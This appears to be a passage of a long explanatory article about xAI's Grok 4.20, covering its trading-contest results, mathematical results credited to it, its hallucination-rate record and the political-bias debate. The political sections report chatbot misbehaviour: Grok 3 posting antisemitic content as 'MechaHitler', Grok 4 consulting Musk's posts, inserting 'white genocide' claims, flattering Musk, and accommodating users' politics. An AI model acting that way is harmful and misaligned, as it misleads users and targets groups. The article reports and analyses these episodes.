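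Grok 4.20 won, and was reportedly the only model to finish with a profit. It ended with an average of about $11,060 per account, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models*, which relied on a post by an X account called X Freeze. Most of the gain came from one account, which returned 34.59%. The other three returned 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%, according to AIgazine. The average return was 10.2%, but it would have been 2% without the best account.

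The published figures also differ. AIgazine gives the average return as 12.11% in one article, and in another says Grok finished with $14,673, which would be a 46.73% gain on a single account. The articles may describe different days, because the model kept trading after the official season.

A betting market whose rules appear on Struct used Nof1's live leaderboard as the official record. But Nof1 doesn't seem to have published a final report on the season, and the news accounts rely on screenshots and social media posts.

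Even with perfect records, the contest would be a weak measure of skill. US exchanges were open for only nine days of the official season, and a few lucky positions can decide such a short contest. If all eight models had been equally good, each would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning. Results also varied between seasons. Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, won the previous season with $12,231, while Grok fell to $4,208, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Qwen3 Max then lost about 40% of its money in season 1.5, judging by AIgazine's figures for balances shortly after the official close.

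The season also ended 11 weeks before the public beta. xAI could have changed the model considerably in that time.

### A mathematician's results

Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, reported that an early internal beta of Grok 4.20 had found a new Bellman function for a problem he was studying with students. His original announcement is hard to find. Video Highlight's *GROK 4.20 cracked the code* (2026), a summary of a video, gives a secondhand account, and AIgazine's adds that Grok took about five minutes to solve a problem that would usually take experts months or years. Neither account gives the formula.

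A Bellman function helps prove that some quantity can never fall below a certain limit. It turns a claim about a whole process into a condition that mathematicians can check one step at a time. Checking a proposed function is often much easier than finding it, so finding one is a promising task for a language model working with an expert.

The problem is probably the one in *Sharp lower bounds for dyadic square functions of indicator functions of sets* (Alpay and Ivanisvili, 2025). It concerns a set A inside the interval from 0 to 1, such as the first quarter. If you pick a point and keep halving the interval, each time keeping the half that contains the point, the share of the remaining interval that belongs to A changes. The dyadic square function at that point is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes.

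For a point in the left half, the share goes from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to either 0 or 1. The changes are 1/4 and 1/2, so the result is √(1/16 + 1/4), or about 0.56. For a point in the right half, the share goes straight from 1/4 to 0, so the result is 0.25. The average over all points is about 0.40. Mathematicians want to know how small this average can be for a set of a given size.

Alpay and Ivanisvili prove that it is at least E[√τ]. τ is the time a continuous random walk, starting at the point equal to the size of A, takes to leave the interval, and E is the average over many such walks. For a small set of size p, this lower bound is roughly proportional to p × log₂(1/p), whereas the classical bound was proportional to p. If A covers 1/1024 of the interval, the logarithm is 10, so the improvement can be substantial.

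It isn't clear that this is Grok's result. The paper dates from February 2025, a year before the public beta, so the bound either came in a later revision or is older than the model. A revision is plausible because the bound closely matches AIgazine's description, which mentions the sharpest possible lower bounds.

Another result is much better documented. In *Grokability in five inequalities*, Ivanisvili and Xie (2026) present five results that they obtained in conversations with Grok and then checked. They link to each conversation and name the version of Grok. Only one of the five results came from Grok 4.20.

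That result concerns convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents, in n-dimensional space. It is about how large their surface area can be when parts farther from the center are given less weight. The maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/4), and in 2003 the mathematician Fedor Nazarov showed that for large n the multiplier is between about 0.287 and 0.64. Grok helped raise the lower figure to 0.31258, an improvement of about 9% and the first since 2003.

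The proof keeps Nazarov's method, which builds a shape by cutting space with many randomly placed flat surfaces, all the same distance from the center. The new bound comes from better choices for that distance and the number of cuts. Ivanisvili and Xie also found that language models could supply some proofs that Nazarov had left to the reader. The mathematics is new and useful, but it refines an existing method and leaves most of the gap between the two limits open.

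Neither result shows how often the model succeeds, because Ivanisvili and Xie report the conversations that worked and don't say how many problems they tried. They are also specialists who knew which questions to ask and could recognize a wrong proof, so another user might not get the same help from the model.

Ivanisvili has continued to use newer xAI systems. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (September 2026) is based on a proof by Grok Bots, which its authors checked and expanded into a full exposition. The proof started from another team's recent paper.

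## The record-low hallucination rate

In March 2026, Grok 4.20 set a record for the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis. When the model didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer only 22% of the time and usually declined to answer. In April, a revised checkpoint lowered the rate to 17%. These results are the best independent support for xAI's claim that the model is unusually truthful, but they measure caution more than knowledge, and several models have since done better. Many accounts credit the model's team of four agents, but Artificial Analysis tested a single agent.

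### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. For one question, the answer is the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

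A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed the bad ones. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a 2020 decision of the Privy Council. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of one web page rather than of Python. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard.

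During the test, a model has no search tool or documents to consult. It is told to say when it doesn't know, because that is better than giving a wrong answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorts each reply into one of four categories. For a question about the heat content of coke, a fuel made from coal, the grader would count "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

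In one of the grader's sample cases, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, one of whom is the right answer. That counts as not attempted, so a model can mention a guess without penalty if it first admits that it doesn't know.

### The three measures

Suppose a model gets C questions right, P partially right and W wrong, and declines D. The three measures are:

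accuracy: a = C / (C + P + W + D)

hallucination rate: h = W / (P + W + D)

index = 100 × (C − W) / (C + P + W + D)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. The index covers every question, adding a point for a right answer, subtracting a point for a wrong one, and counting anything else as zero. It runs from −100 to 100.

The share of questions a model doesn't get right is 1 − a, and it answers a fraction h of those wrongly. Its wrong answers therefore make up (1 − a)h of the whole test, which gives a simple link between the three measures:

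index = 100 × [a − (1 − a)h]

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 40 right, 30 wrong and 5 partially right, and declines 25. Its accuracy is 40%. Of the 60 questions it didn't get fully right, it answered 30 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 50%. Its index is 40 − 30 = 10.

### The record and the accuracy behind it

Artificial Analysis announced the 22% result in a March post on X. Elizabeta Kuzevska, co-founder of the consultancy Revenue Experts AI, quotes the post in full. The previous best was 25%, from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder reported the record as a 78% "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Each model missed thousands of questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the three-point gap.

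Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* also shows two older Claude Opus models at 0% in a ranking from just before the record. These zeros look like missing data, because the company had measured 48% for one of the models, Claude 4.1 Opus, in November 2025.

By late April, Artificial Analysis ranked the revised checkpoint, 0309 v2, first with a hallucination rate of 17%. The original was second at 22%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was third at 25%.

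Accuracy got much less attention. A published figure for the March checkpoint is hard to find, but the figure for v2, the revised Grok 4.20, can be calculated from two later announcements. Grok 4.3 had an accuracy of 35%, which Artificial Analysis reported was eight points higher than v2's. So v2 got about 27% of the questions right, well below Grok 4's 41%.

The table converts the published rates into results per 100 questions. The last column is the share of wrong answers among those the grader marked right or wrong.

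| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 41 | 38 | 21 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 21 | 65 | 25% | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% | 31% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 32% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% | 33% |

When v2 gave an answer on this test, it was wrong nearly a third of the time, so its 17% hallucination rate does not mean that 83% of its answers were right. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts in the field, so its error rate on everyday questions should be much lower.

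The newer Groks also look much more alike in the last column. Grok 4.5 has three times the hallucination rate of v2, but its answers are almost as reliable. The main difference is that it answers about twice as many questions.

### What a low rate rewards

A model that declined every question would be useless, but its hallucination rate would be 0%. Its index would also be 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the paper came out, because only three scored above zero.

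Something close to this has since happened. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Judging by its name, it has about one billion parameters. Musk has said that Grok 4 has three trillion. Several other models of about MiniCPM5-1B's size got between 4% and 7% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% right, its index would be about 4, roughly the same as Grok 4's.

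An even smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, had the fifth-lowest rate, excluding two zeros, in the ranking before Grok set its record, but it answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly. The grader counts an empty reply as a refusal, so a tiny model may sometimes get credit for caution when it has failed to respond.

Grok 4.20 did better than Claude Haiku 4.5, with about twice as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Its index was about 15 by the formula (27 − 73 × 0.17), while Haiku's was about −8. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader in April, scored much higher, at 33.

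xAI's next two models moved in the opposite direction on hallucination and still improved on the index:

- For Grok 4.3, the formula gives 35 − 65 × 0.25, or about 19. The published index is 18, and rounding in the two percentages is enough to explain the difference.
- For Grok 4.5, it gives 52 − 48 × 0.54, or about 26, which matches the published figure.

Both published figures come from Artificial Analysis's *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.5's hallucination rate was more than double the earlier model's, but it gave 17 more right answers per 100 questions and only about 10 more wrong ones.

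The two measures can diverge like this because of the scoring rule. If a model has a probability p of being right, an answer is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever p is above one half. To get a high index, a model should therefore answer every question it is more likely to get right than wrong, but a very low hallucination rate requires answering only when it is almost certain.

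Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the net benefit per 100 questions is about 27 − 12.4k for v2 and 52 − 25.9k for Grok 4.5. The two are equal when k is a little under 2, and v2 is better above that. A lawyer who wants dates for a court filing might reasonably prefer v2, while someone writing a pub quiz, who will check the answers anyway, would do better with Grok 4.5. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, v2 is better only once k reaches nearly 3.

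### Who holds the record now

Grok 4.20 had lost the record by September at the latest. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%, all below Grok's 17%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon is second with 11%. Artificial Analysis introduced this version in October, removing questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Grok's.

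Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest index, 54. With that index and its 11% hallucination rate, the formula gives an accuracy of about 59%. So a model can be cautious and still answer most of the questions correctly, which Grok 4.20 did not do on the earlier version.

xAI still advertises "the lowest hallucination rate on the market" for Grok 4.20. That was a fair description of this one test in the spring, but it is now out of date.

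### A single agent set the record

The test results don't support the many accounts that credit the record to the four agents checking each other's work. Artificial Analysis labels the two entries "Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)" and "Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)", after the single-agent version. xAI sells multi-agent mode to developers as a separate model, which Cloudflare lists as `grok-4.20-multi-agent-0309`. Artificial Analysis's v2 page covers only the reasoning and non-reasoning versions.

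Musk may have added to the confusion. Kuzevska shows that he praised Grok 4.20 Heavy, the 16-agent version, in a 12 March reply to Artificial Analysis' announcement, so readers could easily assume that the scores were for Heavy.

Verdent makes a related mistake. It cites the 78% result as evidence for the multi-agent design, along with an 83% figure that it attributes to xAI's internal testing. But 83% is also 100 minus the 17% that Artificial Analysis reported for v2, so Verdent may have attributed an independent test of a single agent to xAI.

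Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have published an AA-Omniscience result for the team, which might do better or worse than one agent. In xAI's own calibration test, the team's stated confidence was less accurate than the single agent's, which is a reason not to assume an improvement.

### Why the model declines so often

The simplest explanation is that xAI trained the model to decline when it is unsure. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can only help. Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes much of the hallucination problem to this scoring, because companies train models to do well on such tests and the models learn to guess. A developer can reverse the incentive by penalizing wrong answers during training. xAI has not said whether it did this with Grok 4.20, but the results look like the product of such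 training. Compared with Grok 4, v2 gave about 25 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 14 fewer right ones.

xAI had also built a cautious model before. Grok 3 mini had a rate of 25% in the ranking from just before the record, almost level with Claude Haiku 4.5, and an accuracy of 15%. Grok 4.1 Fast, a much more recent model, had a rate of 72%. Such a large difference between models from one company suggests that caution depends heavily on training choices.

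Size may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Artificial Analysis has found that larger models tend to answer more questions correctly and are often more confident. According to Musk, Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, which would put the predecessor at about 500 billion, a sixth the size of Grok 4. If Grok 4.20 was about that small, it could probably store fewer obscure facts. However, xAI hasn't disclosed its size, and small models aren't always cautious. Many in the ranking had hallucination rates above 90%.

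Good instruction following could also help keep the rate low, since the model is instructed in the test to admit when it doesn't know. The March checkpoint had the top score on the instruction-following test IFBench. But v2 did slightly worse on IFBench and still hallucinated less, so this can't be the whole explanation. If the instruction matters, Grok 4.20 may guess more often in ordinary use, where few people tell a chatbot they prefer no answer to a wrong one.

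Reasoning probably contributed as well. Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 72% with reasoning and 82% without it, and Grok 4 Fast had rates of 66% and 78%. Writing out intermediate steps may help a model detect when an answer is uncertain. The effect isn't universal, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better without reasoning, but developers who use the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 shouldn't expect a rate of 17%.

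### The claim of a fall from 12% to 4.2%

Many articles say that Grok 4.20's hallucination rate fell from about 12% to 4.2%, a 65% reduction. These numbers can't come from AA-Omniscience, where the record low was 17%.

On 20 February, days after the launch, Intelligibberish reported "65%" fewer hallucinations than Grok 4.1 and noted that xAI had published no technical post or paper on the new design. On 9 March, Intelligibberish attributed the figures of 12% and 4.2% to xAI. Verdent also attributes them to xAI but describes the 12% as the rate of "single-model baselines". *Grok 4.20 Returns*, on the technology site BestHub, credits the design with a cut of about 65% and also mentions that xAI released the model without an official blog post.

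A comparison with Grok 4.1 would measure the effect of every change between the two models, including new training. Isolating the effect of the team would require a comparison with a single Grok 4.20 agent. xAI's comparison of the two modes in its model card did not include a hallucination rate.

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also fell by about 66%, from 64% for Grok 4 to 22% for Grok 4.20. The claim can't be based on that result, because it is at least two weeks older than the March checkpoint that Artificial Analysis tested, so the match is a coincidence.

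Without knowing the test, it is impossible to tell whether 4.2% is the share of replies that contain an error, the share of individual statements that are false, or something else. A model could easily score 4.2% on one of these measures and 17% on AA-Omniscience, where the rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly.

### Accuracy with search and on news

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how Grok 4.20 performs when it can look things up, which is how many people use it. It also includes very little news. Fewer than 2% of the original questions were about information that first became available in 2025.

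Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate can be a good choice for work with search tools, because it is more likely to search when it lacks the answer. But knowledge still helps a model search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, gives the example of a question about MCP, where a model that doesn't recognize the Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

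The available tests of Grok 4.20 with search are small and informal. In March, Kuzevska asked Grok 4.20 Heavy, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same 22 questions, once each. Eight of the questions tested factual accuracy. Grok, ChatGPT and Claude each got seven of those right by Kuzevska's count, and Gemini got four.

Three of the eight questions asked for unavailable information, such as a private company's revenue, or about something that didn't exist, such as a made-up award. Grok declined to answer or pointed out the problem each time, while Gemini named a winner of the award. This is consistent with Grok's record-low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, although that rate is for a single agent and these answers came from Heavy, which uses 16.

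The question Grok got wrong was about recent news. Kuzevska asked how many Chinese aircraft had flown near Taiwan on 7 March. CNN had reported a long lull in flights, interrupted only on 6 March, when Taiwan detected two aircraft. Grok replied that Taiwan had reported two aircraft on 7 March and cited the Japan Times and Reuters. All four models made the same mistake, even though each had correctly dated the flights to 6 March when asked earlier about the lull.

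Kuzevska considers the citations fabricated and calls the error a "date-shift". The models may instead have found articles published on 7 March about the previous day's flights and confused the two dates. Either way, a user who saw two respected news organizations cited would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

AA-Omniscience misses this kind of error mainly because the models have no articles to misread. Kuzevska's explanation is that the test measures something else, which is only partly right. The grader would still mark a wrong date as incorrect, and that would raise the hallucination rate.

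AI Tool Briefing's *Grok 4.20 Review* (2026) describes a slightly larger test, with 50 questions on recent events, technical specifications, history and science. Grok got 47 right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 and ChatGPT got 44. The reviewer took this as rough confirmation of the 4.2% claim, but differences of two or three answers could easily be luck. The test also didn't include a single-agent Grok, so it can't show that checking between agents reduced errors.

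The reviewer attributes all three of Grok's mistakes to its use of outdated X posts as sources. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but relying on outdated posts is a plausible weakness for a model with a dedicated tool for searching X. Training a model to decline to answer when it can't recall a fact won't necessarily help if a search returns an outdated post that sounds certain.

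## The "non-woke" claim and how the model answers political questions

On 17 February 2026, the day the beta opened, Musk posted that "Grok 4.20 is BASED", using internet slang for being unafraid to say what others find offensive. He called it the "only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land" and called other AIs "weak sauce". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* reproduces the dated post.

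That post doesn't contain the word "non-woke". IBTimes UK attributes the word to Musk but quotes no sentence of his that contains it. It was an unnamed xAI spokesperson who told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that a "woke mind virus" had lobotomized every other major model (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). "Woke" is a term, used mostly by critics, for left-wing views on subjects such as race and gender.

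The public evidence for the "non-woke" claim was a handful of screenshots. Researchers have since measured the political lean of earlier and later versions of Grok, but apparently not of Grok 4.20.

### The four "stolen land" answers

Musk's post showed four chatbots' answers to the same question. Grok's began, "No, the United States is not simply 'on stolen land'". It described the phrase as a "modern rhetorical slogan" and added that all habitable land on Earth had changed hands many times. ChatGPT's "short answer" was yes, and it cited "conquest, coercion, broken treaties, or forced removal of Indigenous peoples". Claude described it as a "contested question" and gave the case for each side, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn't Built on Stolen Land*. Gemini described the answer as "complex".

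Miller reports that Claude "ultimately" said yes, but Landymore is more specific about what Claude wrote, so it is probably safer to count Claude and Gemini as declining to choose.

In Musk's own screenshots, ChatGPT said yes as directly as Grok said no, which contradicts the claim that only Grok gave a straight answer. Grok was the only one to say no, though it qualified its answer with the word "simply".

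The two chatbots' answers differ less on history than on the meaning of "stolen". If it means taken by force or by breaking treaties, ChatGPT's answer holds for much of the country. Grok's argument that conquest happened everywhere is a reason not to single out the United States, but it doesn't show that the land was acquired fairly.

Two more comparisons also spread on social media, both of which demanded a yes or a no. Musk himself shared the one about whether President Trump is racist. Miller describes the results:

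| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Complex | Contested |
| Is President Trump racist? | No | Declined to choose | Declined to choose | Declined to choose |
| Was Trump right to authorize the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Declined to choose | Declined to choose |

Grok took a side every time, always the one most American conservatives would prefer. Katie Miller, a talk show host and former government adviser, wrote that the Iran answers made it clear which AI the military should use. But whether a strike was right is a matter of judgment, and a one-word answer isn't more truthful than a longer one.

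### Why the screenshots prove little

Other people got different answers from Grok. Landymore asked about stolen land and got the answer that many historians and legal scholars describe the country's acquisition of much of its territory as "theft, coercion, or violation of treaties". An X user posted a conflicting answer on the day of Musk's announcement. The beta was opt-in, so both may have been using an older Grok. Alternatively, Grok 4.20 may have given different answers on different tries.

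If a model answers no to this question 30% of the time, someone who asks it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one no (1 − 0.7⁵) and can post that answer. Nobody outside xAI knows how many times Musk or his staff asked, what came earlier in the conversation, or which standing instructions the model had.

A political lean is a pattern across many questions, so a single answer wouldn't establish one, even if Grok repeated it every time. A fair test would also need questions where the blunt answer annoys conservatives, to see whether Grok is equally blunt on those.

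### How a developer shapes political answers

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes several stages at which a model can acquire political tendencies. A model first learns to predict text, and absorbs the views common in that text. It isn't a useful assistant yet, and may follow a question about the capital of France with another about the capital of Germany.

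The developer then trains the model on sample questions with good answers. Models generalize well from these examples, and researchers have done this with as few as 1,000. A fairly small number of answers about taxes or abortion might therefore affect how a model handles politics in general.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same question and people rank them. Training then rewards answers like those ranked higher. Raters need instructions on what to prefer. If raters favor a list of arguments over a verdict, the model will learn to avoid verdicts. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with the user, which is one source of sycophancy.

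After training, the developer can add a system prompt with instructions on political questions, or filters that block or change some answers. Outsiders see only the final answer and usually can't tell which step produced it.

A model can lean left without anyone intending it to. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models lean left partly because they learn to trust expert bodies and mainstream journalism, and partly because their training text comes from many countries where American liberal positions are ordinary. The post also cites research in which training for truthfulness alone produced a modest left-leaning tendency. This could be a problem for Musk, who wants a model that is both maximally truthful and not left-wing.

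### The episodes of July 2025

xAI's experience in the summer of 2025 shows how badly a change to the system prompt can go. Musk was already unhappy with Grok. After a killing that he blamed on the "murderously violent" far left, Grok told users that the evidence didn't support his claim about the left. Musk called one such answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote "Working on it", according to Fast Company (2025).

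xAI then updated the prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. In the second week of July, Grok 3 posted antisemitic tropes on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) guessed that the new instructions had caused the posts. xAI instead blamed other instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text was not in the prompts xAI had published, so the public collection was incomplete.

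Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt alone explained the behavior, since a small prompt edit doesn't make other companies' models talk like Nazis. If a few lines could do this to Grok, its training must have left it unusually easy to steer.

Grok 4, released the same week, had a different problem. It sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering questions about controversial subjects. Willison reproduced this in *Grok* (2025) on the first attempt by asking which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched for Musk's posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

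xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and looked up what the company or Musk had said. In other words, nobody had told it to copy Musk. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

A different line in Grok 4's prompt covered partisan questions. If a user tried to force a certain format, Grok could "ignore those user-imposed restrictions and pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", according to the copy in *Don't Change My View* (2025). This would let a model refuse a yes-or-no question about Trump, but in the screenshots from February and March 2026, Grok 4.20 answered such questions in the form the user demanded. xAI may have dropped the line by then, or the model may not have acted on it. It is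 hard to tell which without an official copy of the newer prompt.

### Early measurements

The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

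Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes. It found that the chatbots had barely changed as Washington's politics shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

Anthropic tested how often models acknowledge opposing views. Grok 4 acknowledged them in 34% of cases, compared with 46% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, and almost never refused to answer, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. The results deserve some caution because Anthropic was testing its competitors, although it published the questions and grading instructions.

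*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in role-play, including Grok 4.1, the version before Grok 4.20. Each of the 20 scenarios, on subjects such as a carbon tax or a halfway house in the neighborhood, put growing pressure on the model to take a side. Other language models scored the answers from −100 (fully conservative) to 100 (fully liberal). Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, while the other seven models each averaged between 25 and 39.

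Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −22 to 7, which includes zero. But zero may not be the center of this scale. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, the judges scored it 15.5. Relative to that score, Grok was about 23 points to the right and the other models were roughly 9 to 23 points to the left. Grok 4.1 was also one of the three judges, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

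### Two Groks at opposite ends

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that a user wouldn't notice in a single answer. They gave models the same request about matched subjects from the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. A judge model scored each pair for consistency in tone and framing, and each answer for how directly it helped. Higher scores are better on both measures.

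| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the seven leading models in the comparison, and Grok 4.3 had the worst. Grok 4.20 was released between them, so their scores give little indication of how it would have done. The scores measure how unevenly a model treats political sides, but not which side it favors.

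### Grok 4.3 on left and right

In mid-2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and counted how often they gave only one side's arguments. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments 40% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers outnumbered them. On trans rights it took only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position.

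The percentages depend heavily on the test's instructions. The Post had limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The LessWrong writer repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and got a similar result, but the left-only share fell to 62% without the word limit and 34% without any of the special instructions. It dropped to 15.8% after the writer removed questions where few members of a party hold the position the test assigned to it, such as whether to conquer other countries for resources. Claude's share fell to zero. The replication didn't include Grok, whose 40% would probably also shrink.

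Timoneda tested whether AI systems' answers depend on the user's politics. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 4.3 moved toward the views of conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers. It did the same on gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned earlier in the conversation. Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. On climate change, Grok accommodated skeptics more than any other system did.

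The largest test used the Swedish election of September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 policy proposals, sending each model nearly 25,000 requests. The scores below are from requests that didn't call the proposal good or bad, on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favor).

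| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Most scores are positive partly because of the wording. A request for an essay on "why" Sweden should do something invites support for it, so the gap between Grok and the other models is more informative than either score alone. On the gender questions, agreeing with the repeal is conservative but agreeing with a third gender is not. Grok took the more conservative side both times, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the result.

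Across all issues with known party positions, however, Grok was about equally close to the center-left Social Democrats and the center-right Moderates. None of the differences in its distance to the parties was statistically significant.

These tests suggest that Grok 4.3 is more conservative than its main rivals on migration, crime and gender, but not consistently right-wing. This is almost the reverse of July 2025, when Grok's answers moved left on many social issues, though the two tests used different questions in different countries. Because the answers change this much between versions, the results for Grok 4.3 are a poor guide to Grok 4.20.

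### Plain answers or the owner's answers

Musk's complaint that rival models are evasive has some support. In Timoneda's experiment, Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion for any user, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Phan and colleagues give an example of uneven caution in which GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked, but refused to write one on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. A user could reasonably want a model that treats both requests alike, but bluntness doesn't guarantee that, and Grok 4.3 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same test.

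Critics argue that Grok's bluntness serves its owner. Landymore calls the stolen land answer the latest example of Musk "tampering with Grok so that it reflects his personal worldview". In an earlier example, from 2025, Grok inserted replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Later, it praised Musk absurdly for a time, ranking his mind above Isaac Newton's. Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts are the best evidence for the critics' view, because anyone could watch them happen. The Decoder also takes the trans rights result as a sign that somebody intervened on that subject.

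But Grok has often contradicted Musk, and the Post's results are hard to reconcile with tight control. The evidence from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, is also mixed. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats. But Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee got no extra benefit. The main effect was to make the most liberal politicians look more liberal and the most conservative ones more conservative.

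The most likely explanation is that xAI can influence Grok's answers on particular subjects but doesn't fully control them. Musk's description of Grok has changed little. In July 2026 he called a new version "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios reported.

### What a neutral answer would be

Part of the dispute is about what neutral means. The Washington Post checked whether answers included arguments from both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a model could pass that test every time and still end every answer by recommending the left-wing policy. A model that always refuses to answer also treats everyone equally, but it isn't useful to anyone.

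Political bias is harder to measure when a question involves facts. The LessWrong writer notes that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and that Republicans used to cite it proudly. A chatbot that repeats this evidence today may be scored as left-wing, even though neither the evidence nor the chatbot has changed. Giving both sides equal space would raise its score for balance but could leave the user with a less accurate idea of what economists know.

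Such choices can make published figures differ widely. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, while the Post found one-sided left-leaning arguments in 80% of GPT-5.5's answers. OpenAI's figure comes from real use, most of which is presumably not political, whereas the Post asked only political questions.

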